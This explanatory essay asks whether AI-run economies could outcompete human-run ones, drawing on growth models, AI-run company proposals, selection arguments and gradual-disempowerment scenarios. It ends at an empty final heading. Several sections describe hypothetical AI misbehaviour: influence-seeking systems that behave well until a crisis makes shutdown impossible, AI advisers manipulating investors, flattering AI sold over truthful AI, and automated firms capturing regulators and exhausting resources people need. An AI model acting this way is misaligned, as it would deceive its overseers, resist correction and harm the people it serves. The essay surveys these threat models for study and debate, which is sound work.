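# Could an AI-Run Economy Outcompete Human-Run Economies, and What Does Capital Accumulation Optimise For?

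## The question and the terms it depends on

An AI-run economy is one in which artificial intelligence systems do nearly all the work and make most decisions about production and investment, whoever owns the assets. In a human-run economy, people make those decisions and do much of the work, using AI at most as a tool. Every national economy today is human-run. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask what would happen if the two existed side by side, or if one gradually became the other.

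Their work raises two questions. The first is whether an AI-run economy would outgrow, undersell or displace economies run by people. The second is about how an economy changes as firms compete, owners reinvest profits in new machines, and some kinds of firm come to make up a larger share of the economy. What does that process favour, and does it still serve people once it no longer depends on their labour?

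### A farm that eats part of its harvest

A farm with 100 sacks of seed grain might sow them and harvest 130. Sowing the same fields next year takes 100 sacks, which is upkeep, and leaves 30 sacks of net output. The people on the farm eat 24 of these and save the other 6 as extra seed. They then have 106 sacks to sow next year, and if yields hold, the farm has grown by 6 percent.

Capital means everything productive that an owner can hold and accumulate. The seed, the barn and the plough are all capital, as are machines, buildings, chips and software in a modern economy. Land is different, because a farmer can buy it but can hardly make more. The reinvestment rate is the share of output, after upkeep, that goes into building more capital. Here it is 6 sacks out of 30, or 20 percent.

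The farm's growth rate is the reinvestment rate (0.2) times the net output from each sack of seed (0.3). If nobody on the farm ate anything, it would grow by 30 percent a year, the fastest rate possible with these yields. Trammell and Korinek's survey of economists' models, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), derives the same rule for a whole economy. When capital is the scarce input, output grows at the rate *sA*, where *s* is the share of output saved and *A* is the productivity of capital.

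The rule holds only while labour and land grow as fast as the supply of seed. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, but doubling the seed alone would not double the harvest. Most estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite suggest that capital is a poor substitute for labour, so each extra machine per worker adds less than the one before, and growth stops unless technology makes workers more productive. AI that can do a farmhand's job would remove this limit, because the farm could use part of its harvest to add more AI workers. Growth could then continue until something else ran short, such as land or energy. Economists disagree widely about how fast it would be.

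Now suppose that hired hands do the work. They receive 18 of the 30 sacks as wages, and the owner of the seed and land keeps 12, eating 6 and sowing 6. The labour share, the part of income that pays for human work, is then 60 percent. The official US release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), puts the labour share of nonfarm business output at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This figure alone is not evidence about AI, because the share can fall for many reasons. Pay can also rise while the share falls. Over the four quarters to that date, real hourly compensation rose by 1.0 percent, while output per hour rose by 2.1 percent. Trammell and Korinek describe how wages could become very high in absolute terms and still shrink towards zero percent of output. In other models, wages themselves fall towards zero.

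Final demand is spending on goods for use, as opposed to goods that go into making other goods, but economists also count investment. It therefore includes both the 24 sacks that people eat and the 6 additional sacks of seed. Household consumption could collapse in an economy without human customers, but final demand need not, because orders for ploughs, seed and new barns count too. This matters for the common objection that such an economy would have nobody to sell to.

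*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) treats humans and machines as two populations on the same footing. Each supplies services to production and absorbs spending that maintains it, improves it or adds to its numbers. In conventional accounts, spending on humans appears as consumption and spending on machines as investment. Together they use up all output, so *X*(human) + *X*(machine) = *Y*, and the equation does not require the human term to be large. Korinek concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". This result shows that such an economy is feasible in a stylised model, but not how likely one is to arise.

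### Tool, decision-maker, owner

AI can be involved in an economy to three degrees. One is as a tool that helps a person make decisions, as when a farmer reads a yield forecast and chooses what to plant. Whether AI stays at that level may matter a good deal. RAND, a US research organisation, simulated an economy that limits AI to tools and one that embraces AI agents. The agent economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, though RAND does not present the scenario as a prediction.

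When AI is the decision-maker, the software chooses the crop, orders the seed and sells the harvest, while the farmer keeps the title to the farm and the profit. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe this role when they define AI agents as autonomous software pursuing goals "on behalf of human principals", meaning the people for whom the agents act. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent that might be told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The human supplies the target and the money, and the agent decides how to reach the target. A firm can also drift into this arrangement through steps that each look sensible. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which the best policy was very nearly to let the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough.

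As an owner, AI would hold the farm and keep the proceeds. No AI system can do this under current US law, which does not recognise AI systems as legal persons (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). An agent "holds no legal title to assets" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees*). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have also banned AI personhood by statute. Hadfield and Koh point out that a state that wanted to make agents answerable in their own right would have to let them hold assets in their own name, so that a court had something to seize.

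Companies make it harder to separate deciding from owning. A company is a legal person that owns property, and according to AI Frontiers, the four state bans do not settle whether software may run one. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2019) argued that a single cooperating human is enough to set up a US company controlled by software, and asked what authority that person would keep if a contract barred them from changing the company's rules.

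Two governments have since proposed to write something similar into law. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" in which an AI agent would manage daily affairs. The company could hold property, take on debts and go to court. It would have one member, a person or another entity, who must keep it adequately funded, and it could operate only within a supervised 30-month trial. Argentina's government sent its Congress a bolder bill, which would make human shareholders optional but keep a human liable for the company's debts (The Next Web, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, 2026). Argentina's Presidencia de la Nación defends the bill by arguing that the riskier AI-operated firms are, the more the law needs to identify the assets behind them.

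The term "AI-run" covers both who makes the decisions and who owns the assets. If software makes the investment decisions, a farm can expand just as quickly under a human owner as under an artificial one, but ownership affects who can eat the grain.

### Four meanings of "outcompete"

Economists' models best capture outcompeting in the sense of growing faster. Suppose a machine farm starts beside the family farm with the same 100 sacks of seed and the same yields. Its machines need no grain, their fuel is part of upkeep, and the farm sows all its net output. After ten years the family farm has about 179 sacks of seed and the machine farm about 1,379. The family's share of the seed has fallen from half to less than an eighth, but the family eats 79 percent more than it did at the start. The family is better off despite growing much more slowly, provided that the machine farm does not need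 anything the family has.

Selling more cheaply means charging less for a particular good. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI-run firms might have lower costs because people pass on knowledge slowly, and most of them dislike work and need supervision, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and developers can, in principle, train them not to shirk. Cheap grain ruins a neighbour who lives by selling grain, but it helps a weaver who buys it. Low prices also don't guarantee growth, since the farm with the cheapest grain won't expand if its owners consume all the profit.

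A third kind of competition is over inputs that nobody can make more of. Say the family rents one of its fields for 5 sacks a year, and the machine farm, which gets more out of the same soil, offers the landlord 10. The family loses the field even though its skill and yields haven't changed. If the family owned the field, the same offer would make it richer. Korinek thinks the scarcity of these irreproducible inputs is the mechanism that endangers humanity. In his model, machines with low productivity compete with people for resources, so supporting more machines means supporting fewer people. More productive machines can be "symbiotic", adding enough output to support more people too.

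In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek describes the pre-industrial centuries as a time when land was the bottleneck and human labour was not particularly valuable. Industrial machinery then made labour the scarce input. If AI makes labour abundant again, land and energy may once more become the bottleneck.

The last meaning is the power to coerce. Korinek separates resources that machines might gain within a system of property rights, through higher productivity or greater patience, from those they might gain outside it, through superior intelligence or brute force. He gives the example of a computer virus, which uses other people's hardware without paying. A family that owns its field is safe from a higher bid, but not from a neighbour who can ignore the deed. Wealth can also become political power. In *The Political-Economic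 Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions.

An economy can outcompete others in one of these senses but not in another. A country can grow faster than its neighbours for decades and still be unable to invade any of them, and a poor country with a strong army may seize what it could not have bought. Forecasting that AI-run firms will be cheaper is therefore different from forecasting that they will control the land, let alone the courts.

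### Goals that someone holds and outcomes that selection produces

Capital accumulation can optimise for something even though capital, such as seed or a data centre, has no aims, because a process can increase a quantity without anyone intending it. That quantity is the process's objective function, whether someone aims at it or selection favours whatever raises it. Selection here means that firms, owners or AI systems that grow faster come to make up a larger share of the economy.

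The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic account in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be a day later, even though no traveller planned anything. If the petrol is moved to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, even though each traveller stays on the same path. Firms are like the travellers, and profit is like the petrol. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking.

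Alchian's argument is weaker than people sometimes take it to be. To survive, a firm needs a positive profit, not the largest possible one, and it only has to do better than its actual rivals, who may all be performing poorly. A firm can also survive by luck, so its long survival is poor evidence that it does anything well. Alchian cites Émile Borel's calculation that if two million Parisians paired off to toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when the players drew level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

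A profitable farm can survive indefinitely without growing, let alone taking over, if its owner consumes the profit. Competition favours whoever accumulates fastest only if profits are reinvested and keep earning a return. The machine farm meets both conditions by assumption, so it would come to hold most of the seed even if its designers never wanted a large farm and only forgot to tell it when to stop. A tax, a spendthrift heir or a shortage of fields could each prevent this.

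An AI agent may also have something like goals of its own. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers train agents to optimise but cannot be sure what the agents are optimising. One firm may therefore contain three different objectives: what the owner asked for, what the agent pursues, and what the market rewards. Making the agent follow the owner faithfully does not change what the market rewards. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Szentes (2024) studies this market selection. He calls a market equilibrium evolutionarily stable if, whenever the software of a few machines changes slightly, market forces contain the spread of the altered machines. If an equilibrium is not stable in this sense, a variant that nobody chose can spread simply because it earns more.

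### Why the two questions need separate answers

An AI-run economy could grow faster than human-run economies and leave people either much richer or with less. People could gain by owning the machines, taxing them or holding land that the machines must rent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets out both cases by dividing output into human consumption, reinvestment and the resources that AI agents use up. If the agents' resource use grows faster than productivity, the surplus left for people shrinks while the economy appears to boom. In the stable case, the agents produce enough to cover their own costs and fund a large rise in human consumption, though the growth figures could look similar in both cases for some time.

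Conversely, if AI-run economies never pull ahead, because energy is short or governments keep people in charge, selection would still go on among human-run firms, and it could favour those that spend less on workers or lobby more effectively. Some researchers expect people to lose influence over the economy in this way, without any contest between rival economies, and call the process gradual disempowerment. Whether it happens depends less on how fast machines can multiply than on who owns them, who gets to consume what they make, and which rules the owners cannot evade.

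## Scenarios in which the economy stops serving people

Gradual disempowerment is a recent name for an older worry. Since 2004, philosophers, bloggers and AI researchers have written scenarios in which an economy keeps growing while people have less and less say over it and eventually get less and less from it. The scenarios describe a mechanism in words, without data or equations. Most of them share an argument:

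1. AI becomes able to do nearly all work, including management and investment, more cheaply than people.
2. Firms and countries that hand more decisions to AI gain ground on those that hold back, so nearly all of them do it.
3. Firms sell a growing share of their output to other firms and a shrinking share to people.
4. People lose the ability to direct output back to themselves, whether as owners, customers or voters.
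5. AI-run firms keep expanding and use up land, energy and other things that people need to live.

The fourth step matters most, because the first three could all happen in a world where everyone lives comfortably on dividends, just as a family could live well by owning a farm that machines run. The scenarios differ mainly in how they explain the loss of control.

### Successors who no longer enjoy anything

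The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two early scenarios of this kind in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). In both, minds run on computers, so their owners can copy and edit them. In the first, it might become profitable to replace parts of a mind with standard modules, until the economy consisted of efficient modules and no one in it was conscious. In the second, minds stay conscious but give up play, humour, love and art, because those who only work earn more and can afford more copies of themselves. People may have evolved a taste for such things partly because they displayed ability to mates and allies, but a future employer could test ability more cheaply.

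In these scenarios, people's successors change gradually, without anyone losing control of a machine, and the ones who multiply fastest have less and less in common with the people who started the process. The argument depends on scarcity. A mind that spends some of its time playing chess will be outnumbered by harder-working rivals, but it will disappear only if they take the resources it runs on. Bostrom's remedy was global coordination, in which a single worldwide decision-maker could tax or restrict the types of mind that would otherwise crowd out the rest.

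### Firms that trade only with each other

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied the argument to companies instead of minds in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with an ordinary company that makes car batteries. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders are saving for retirement, and its customer is a mother who drives her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. Next, an algorithm-run investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between factories. If the same thing happens everywhere, the economy can build mines, roads and factories indefinitely and benefit no one.

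Alexander also gives a minimal example in which one firm makes steel using mining robots and another makes mining robots out of steel. Suppose each robot lasts a year, produces 10 tonnes of steel in its lifetime, and takes 8 tonnes to build. A hundred robots then produce 1,000 tonnes, which is enough for 125 robots the next year. The two firms can grow by 25 percent a year without selling anything to households.

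In Korinek's accounting, spending on machines can replace spending by people. This counters the usual objection that production needs human buyers and would falter if people had no wages. A shortage of shoppers would bankrupt many firms that sell to the public, but it would not by itself stop a steelmaker whose customers are building more robots.

Alexander's own version of the objection is harder to answer. The first companies exist to sell to people, the next ones exist to supply those companies, and so on, so every chain of orders should end with a person who wants something. Every chain of share ownership should also end with a person. A rich person could pay to set up a closed loop of steel and robot production, but it is unclear why anyone would want to.

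The loop therefore needs an owner who wants growth for its own sake, or one who has stopped paying attention. Alexander mentions a philanthropist who endows an automated charity to support mathematics forever. The charity would pursue a goal that no living person holds, although it would steer only as much of the economy as its money could buy. A government that wants a larger army would also sustain the loop, as would a fund instructed to reinvest everything. Alexander also suggests that errors could build up along a supply chain. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from the final customer, and each layer serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something that no customer wants.

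The need for buyers also protects fewer people than it seems to. One of Alexander's readers replied that a few million very rich people would remain consumers even if AI made everyone else's work obsolete. The economy would then still serve human wants, but only those of people with money.

Alexander himself did not expect this future. He thought a superintelligent AI would probably appear in a laboratory and upend everything before anyone could build an economy around it.

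### How owners could lose control

A shareholder who receives no benefit from a company can normally sack the managers. Two later scenarios are attempts to explain why this remedy might stop working.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the economy could stop serving people because some goals are harder to measure than others. Trial and error works well for a goal that can be measured quickly, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, but poorly for helping Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects society to get much better at hitting measurable targets and to lose sight of what they stood for. Profit, for example, is a rough measure of how well a company serves its customers, but a system that pushes profit hard enough will also raise it by manipulating customers and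 capturing regulators. Investors would still own shares in name, but their advisers would manipulate them into believing that their money was having the effects they wanted.

For a while people would notice such failures and choose better targets. Eventually the economy would become too complicated for people to judge unaided, and the targets too would be chosen by automated trial and error. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. Christiano stresses that people really would be getting richer during part of this time, so there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

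Christiano also warns that developers could end up with AI systems that seek influence, because they keep whichever systems do well in training, and doing well is a way to gain influence. Such systems would be useful and well behaved until a crisis, such as a war or a cyberattack, made it impossible for people to switch them off and recover.

The first half of this argument rests on the claim that the gap between AI's performance on easily measured goals and on hard-to-measure ones will grow faster than people's ability to correct for it. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions why this gap should matter more than others. AI also does better where data are plentiful, and things that are easy to measure don't always provide much data. A country's GDP, for example, is easy to measure but yields a few hundred data points at most. Christiano gives reasons to expect the problem but doesn't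 estimate its size.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, blames competition. In his main story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Largely automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, because they can negotiate faster than firms run by people. They form what Critch calls a production web, which needs no input from outside.

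The web is protected from antitrust action because it sells people many cheap goods. Antitrust law is concerned with harm to consumers, and consumers seem to be doing very well. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities and cannot shut them down. The companies then exhaust farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

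Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the web, and countries with strict rules have to relax them or lose business. Every version ends the same way, and Critch argues that competitive pressure produces this ending whichever firm or official takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Persuading one company to keep people in charge would therefore achieve little if its rivals did not follow.

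The different versions show that the order of automation matters little, but they are weaker evidence that the ending is hard to avoid, because Critch wrote the same failure of government into each. The stories also leave a gap, because management software that worked faithfully for shareholders would keep paying them and would tell them when their water was running out. Competition could still weaken the shareholders' control. A board might start with weekly meetings to check the software's decisions, then cut them to one a year after finding that rivals without such meetings close deals sooner. Every board might wish that the others would slow down. But people would die as a result only if the software were at least somewhat unfaithful or the boards were very bad at making agreements.

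### Why markets have served people so far

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures now mostly produce things people want, and that people keep them that way through two kinds of influence. Explicit influence is deliberate choice, such as voting or buying one brand instead of another. Implicit influence exists because these systems cannot function without human labour and thought.

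Firms need workers, so they pay wages, and they compete to make what workers want to spend those wages on. They also have some reason to care whether their workers are healthy, educated and willing to turn up. These incentives don't depend on anyone being kind. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate the implicit influence this gives workers because no one has ever seen an economy without it.

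If AI takes over the work, most people earn less from wages and have less influence as customers, so firms have less reason to make things for them. People's remaining choices may also have less influence if AI systems do their shopping and manage their savings. Where markets already reward harmful behaviour, such as selling addictive products, AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

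Kulveit and colleagues describe four forces that would drive firms to adopt AI even if many people disliked the result. One is competitive pressure. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will be slower and more expensive than one that does not, so it will lose customers. Even a company with no wish to replace anyone would therefore have reason to adopt AI to stay in business.

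AI systems are also easier to scale than a human workforce. It takes years to train an engineer, and nobody can copy one. A company that has one AI system able to do the engineer's job can run a thousand of them as soon as it can pay for the computers. In earlier waves of automation, a machine usually took over a single task and people moved to others. AI could take over those tasks too.

Companies can also deploy AI faster than legislators and regulators can understand it and respond. Rules introduced after an industry has reorganised around AI are harder to enforce, because reversing the change would mean shutting down services people rely on.

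The last force, anticipatory disinvestment, can begin before AI is good enough to replace anyone. A student who expects AI to read medical scans in ten years has less reason to spend those years training as a radiologist, and hospitals and governments have less reason to pay for the training. If enough of them reason this way, there will be fewer skilled radiologists, and AI will look better by comparison. Even a forecast that was too optimistic about AI can therefore help bring about the outcome it predicted.

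These forces explain why firms would hand over work and decisions to AI, but much less about why people would lose the proceeds. The paper attributes that loss to the way the economy, the state and culture affect each other. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens and may listen to them less. Companies that grow rich through AI can lobby for laws that favour more of it. People who spend their days with AI systems may come to think that handing over power is sensible or even admirable. Each change weakens a means that people might have used to correct the others.

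One possible outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of economic influence but may still live well. For example, a family could live well even if its farm grew more slowly than the machine-run farm beside it.

In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. The first form can turn into the second if AI-run firms bid against people for the same scarce inputs. For example, if people's income doubles while the prices of food and housing triple, they can buy less of both, however much the economy has grown.

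Some people don't regard relative disempowerment as a harm. In a reply to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy declined during the industrial revolution, and few people now regret it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, draws the opposite lesson from the same case, because English landowners missed out on most of the new wealth despite their land and political connections. Both can be right about the aristocracy, but the landowners lost relative power to other people, so their decline is weak evidence about whether an economy would provide for humans who had lost power to machines.

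### Would obedient AI remove the danger?

The most detailed reply to the paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, by the researcher Tom Davidson. He agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners could have AI invest for them, so they would not need to be good at business. Competition gives them a reason to let AI make money without supervision, but no reason to give the money away. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them.

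Davidson concludes that the danger is really one of two familiar risks. Either the AI is misaligned and does not do what its owners want, or it obeys them and a few owners end up with most of the power. He doubts that presidents and heads of AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them, since they are few and could make a deal. He accepts that even well-aligned AI could disempower everyone, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He describes his notes as very rough.

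Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that the answer depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI carries out humanity's considered wishes, the problem disappears. If it means that AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves, Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can still happen. An AI system working for a tax office or a company would serve the institution, whose head may have little say in what it does. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide how to spend them. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Charles I and Louis XVI were executed and later monarchs gave way partly to avoid the same fate.

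The paper also argues that living on capital is more fragile than living on wages. Property rights and taxes work only if a state enforces them. A worker who is robbed of her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If almost everyone lived like the pensioner, a state that stopped protecting them could do far more harm. Davidson replied that people already depend completely on the state to enforce the rules.

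The sharpest disagreement is over how much capability AI loses by being made safe. One of the authors expects safe AI to be much less capable than unsafe AI, so firms will use unsafe AI even when they know how to build safe AI. Davidson would call that misalignment, and he agrees that competition could cause it. In the blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic than either of them. He treats disempowerment as the default even if AI is aligned to its users and developers, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

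Davidson's objection succeeds against the claim that competition alone would disempower everyone. But even in his version, people who own no capital would lose their wages and depend on what the owners or the state chose to give them. His best attempt to defend the paper's argument also shows how the owners might be misled. AI companies might find that flattering systems sell better than truthful ones and come to believe their own marketing, so that even the people in charge are never warned. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely because firms need accurate advice about anything they can check.

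### How likely are the scenarios?

These scenarios show that an outcome is possible and how it could happen, but not how likely it is. Alexander's example of two firms refutes the claim that an economy cannot run without shoppers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the need for workers, which supports human welfare, would disappear even if no AI system ever rebelled.

Vivid detail can make a story feel more likely, but each added step makes it less likely. If each of the five steps at the start of this section had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 17 percent chance. Christiano says of his own scenarios, "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." Critch answers that many different paths can lead to the same place, so the total risk may be much larger than the risk of any one story. That is correct if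 the paths really are different, but if they all require governments to fail in the same way, adding more of them raises the total very little.

The early steps, such as AI adoption, are easier to measure than the most important one, people's loss of control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that figures on AI adoption do not separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. A programmer who has AI write all her code may be getting exactly what she wants, or she may no longer understand the product well enough to change it. The figures would be the same in both cases, so the essay proposes also interviewing people who use AI in each industry.

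## What a market economy maximises

Kulveit and colleagues think markets have served people largely because firms needed them as workers. Welfare economics, which compares outcomes by how well off they leave people, has an older and more exact explanation. In it, people influence the economy by spending, regardless of whether their money comes from wages, rent or a government grant. This explanation also gives "objective function" a precise meaning for a single firm and for a whole market.

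### What a firm maximises

A textbook firm takes prices as given and picks the inputs and outputs that earn the most profit. When profits arrive over many years, economists use present value, which counts next year's dollar for less than today's because today's dollar can earn interest. Suppose a machine costs $100 and earns $60 at the end of each of the next two years. At 5 percent interest those earnings are worth about $112 today, so the firm buys the machine. At 15 percent they are worth about $98, which is less than the machine costs, so the firm doesn't buy it.

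A firm that maximises present value will sometimes stop growing. Once none of its possible projects earns more than the interest rate, it does better to pay its profits to its owners, who may spend them.

Profit also leaves out the costs a firm imposes on other people, which economists call externalities. The essay *A market is a neural network* gives the example of Volkswagen, which raised its profits by writing software to cheat on emissions tests.

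Replacing managers with obedient AI would not remove such harms. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals take account of everyone it affects. In their example, a developer runs a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network for as long as possible, and he continues after learning that it is increasing political polarisation. Better engineering would not reduce the polarisation, because the system already does what he wants, but a law might.

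### The first welfare theorem

Nobody sets an objective for a whole market, but under the right conditions, buying and selling lead to an outcome that a planner might have chosen. In a competitive equilibrium, prices balance supply and demand for every good. By the first welfare theorem, any such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning no rearrangement could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

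To prove this, suppose a feasible rearrangement made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their old one, or they could have switched to it and had money left over for something more. Together, the new baskets cost more than the economy's entire income. But that income already includes the largest profits firms can make at current prices, so no feasible set of goods can be worth more, and the rearrangement is impossible.

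*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists the conditions for the first welfare theorem. Markets must exist for everything that affects people's welfare, and nobody may impose costs on others without paying for them. Buyers and sellers must be unable to influence prices. People must have well-defined preferences and always want a little more of something. No real economy meets all of these conditions, so economists mostly use the theorem as a checklist of what can go wrong.

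An efficient outcome can be terrible. If one person owned all the food and everyone else was starving, feeding them would make the owner worse off, so the famine would be efficient.

Perrier adds that the theorem depends on whose welfare counts. It used to be obvious that farmers counted and ploughs did not, but an AI system might be a tool, a delegate choosing on someone's behalf, an agent acting for itself, or a being with experiences of its own. Perrier leaves tools and delegates out of the comparison and includes the other two. Suppose a data centre uses electricity for purposes that benefit no person. Giving that electricity to a town would make no one worse off if the data centre's software is a tool, but it would harm the software if the software counts. Perrier does not claim that any current system counts, and shows that the old proof still works once someone has settled who counts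 and markets or laws cover the new conditions.

### How much each person counts

Many different outcomes are efficient, and the first welfare theorem doesn't distinguish among them. Negishi (1960) proved in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, where utility is a number that is higher for outcomes a person prefers. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the extra utility they would get from one more dollar.

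A planner who maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities keeps moving bread between them until another loaf would add the same amount to the sum whoever received it. In a market, a poor person stops buying bread while another loaf would still do her a lot of good, because she needs the money for other things. A rich person stops when another loaf would do him hardly any good. The planner would choose the market's distribution only if the poor person's utility had a much smaller weight than the rich person's.

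Negishi's method starts with arbitrary weights, finds the planner's best allocation and checks whether each person could afford their part of it. It then raises the weight of anyone with money left over and lowers the weight of anyone who has overspent. Negishi proved that some set of weights balances every budget, and that the planner's allocation is then a market equilibrium. The proof assumes there are no increasing returns, where doubling every input more than doubles output. AI may violate this assumption, since training a model is expensive and running another copy is cheap.

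A market economy maximises wealth-weighted welfare, a sum of people's well-being in which those with more purchasing power count for more. Equitable Growth's *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (2003), a comic dialogue by the economist Brad DeLong, gives examples of these weights. If the marginal utility of wealth falls with the square of wealth, someone 20 times as rich as a professor has 400 times the professor's weight, and Bill Gates has about 16 trillion times the weight of an average Bengali peasant. The weights depend heavily on how fast marginal utility is assumed to fall. With logarithmic utility, as DeLong notes in a *Must-Read* post for Equitable Growth, each person's weight is their lifetime wealth, so someone 20 times as rich counts 20 times as much.

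### When output grows and people's weight shrinks

Logarithmic utility makes it easy to see what would happen if people's share of wealth fell. Suppose people share an economy with AI systems that own assets and buy things for their own use. The law does not allow this today, but a fund that spent money with no human beneficiary would have the same effect. Let *w* be people's share of wealth, *h* the goods they receive, *m* the goods the AI systems receive and *Y* total output. The market then maximises

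*w* ln(*h*) + (1 − *w*) ln(*m*), where *h* + *m* = *Y*.

At the maximum, moving a small amount of goods from one group to the other leaves the sum unchanged, so *w*/*h* = (1 − *w*)/*m*. This gives *h* = *wY*, so people's share of the goods equals their weight. If both groups have the same tastes, people's share of the land equals their weight too. Suppose output grows twentyfold while people's weight falls from 90 to 10 percent.

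| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output of goods | 1 | 20 |
| People's weight | 90% | 10% |
| People's goods | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AI systems' goods | 0.1 | 18.0 |
| People's share of a fixed amount of land | 90% | 10% |

People end up with more than twice as many goods and one ninth of the land. Whether they are better off depends on how much they need land for homes and food. With logarithmic utility for both, they are worse off if land takes more than about 27 percent of their spending. Owning the land would protect them, because they would collect the rent. If people owned all of it and land took 27 percent of everyone's spending, they would receive at least 27 percent of all income, so their weight could not fall to 10 percent.

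Both columns of the table show efficient outcomes, and in both the market maximises its weighted sum. A change in the weights alone could lower human welfare, without any market failure.

### An automated economy with human customers

*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes an economy in which no person works or manages anything. Its aim is to maximise the goods that reach consumers, each weighted by its price. McAllester compares this to a form of democracy in which people vote by buying things.

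McAllester builds on the work of Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who invented a method for planning production in 1939. The economy starts with natural resources, such as land, and a list of production processes, each of which turns certain inputs into certain outputs at an adjustable rate. A plan is feasible if it doesn't use more of anything than nature and the other processes supply. Some goods, such as engines, may be used only to make other goods. McAllester calls these internal goods. They have no consumer price, so the planner needs another way to value them.

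Suppose there are 100 plots of land. It takes two plots to grow a sack of wheat and one sack to make a crate of bread, which households buy for $60. People buy wheat and land only to make bread. The best plan uses all the land and makes 50 crates. Since a crate sells for $60, the sack of wheat it requires must be worth $60, and each of the two plots that grow the sack must be worth $30. These values are shadow prices, which come from the planning problem rather than from market transactions.

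At these prices, the farm and the bakery both break even. An older kind of farm that needs three plots per crate would use $90 of land to make $60 of bread, so it stays closed. Kantorovich showed that this pattern holds in general. A plan is optimal if and only if there are shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. A central planner could therefore hand decisions to separate profit-seeking firms and get the same plan.

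McAllester acknowledges that the test has limits. It considers only small changes to the current plan, so it can miss a much better plan that is very different. It also gives a consumer price of zero to anything people cannot yet buy, so it may overlook a product they would love. The test describes an economy at a single moment, whereas a real economy would have to keep measuring prices and adjusting. McAllester leaves open whether an automated system would stay on target as it did so. He also sets aside the unfairness of giving rich people more influence, but suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

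His most important assumption is that all the final consumers are human. Suppose AI systems have their own money and will pay $40 a plot for places to put computers that serve no human customer. Land now costs $40 a plot and wheat $80 a sack, so the bakery breaks even only if bread sells for $80 a crate. Households buy less bread, and the computers take the land this frees. Every active process still breaks even and the plan still maximises consumption weighted by price, because the mathematics doesn't depend on what kind of buyer is paying. If the computers did serve human customers, their sites would be internal goods, and the rent would be worth paying only if those customers valued the results enough.

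### Producing to consume and investing to grow

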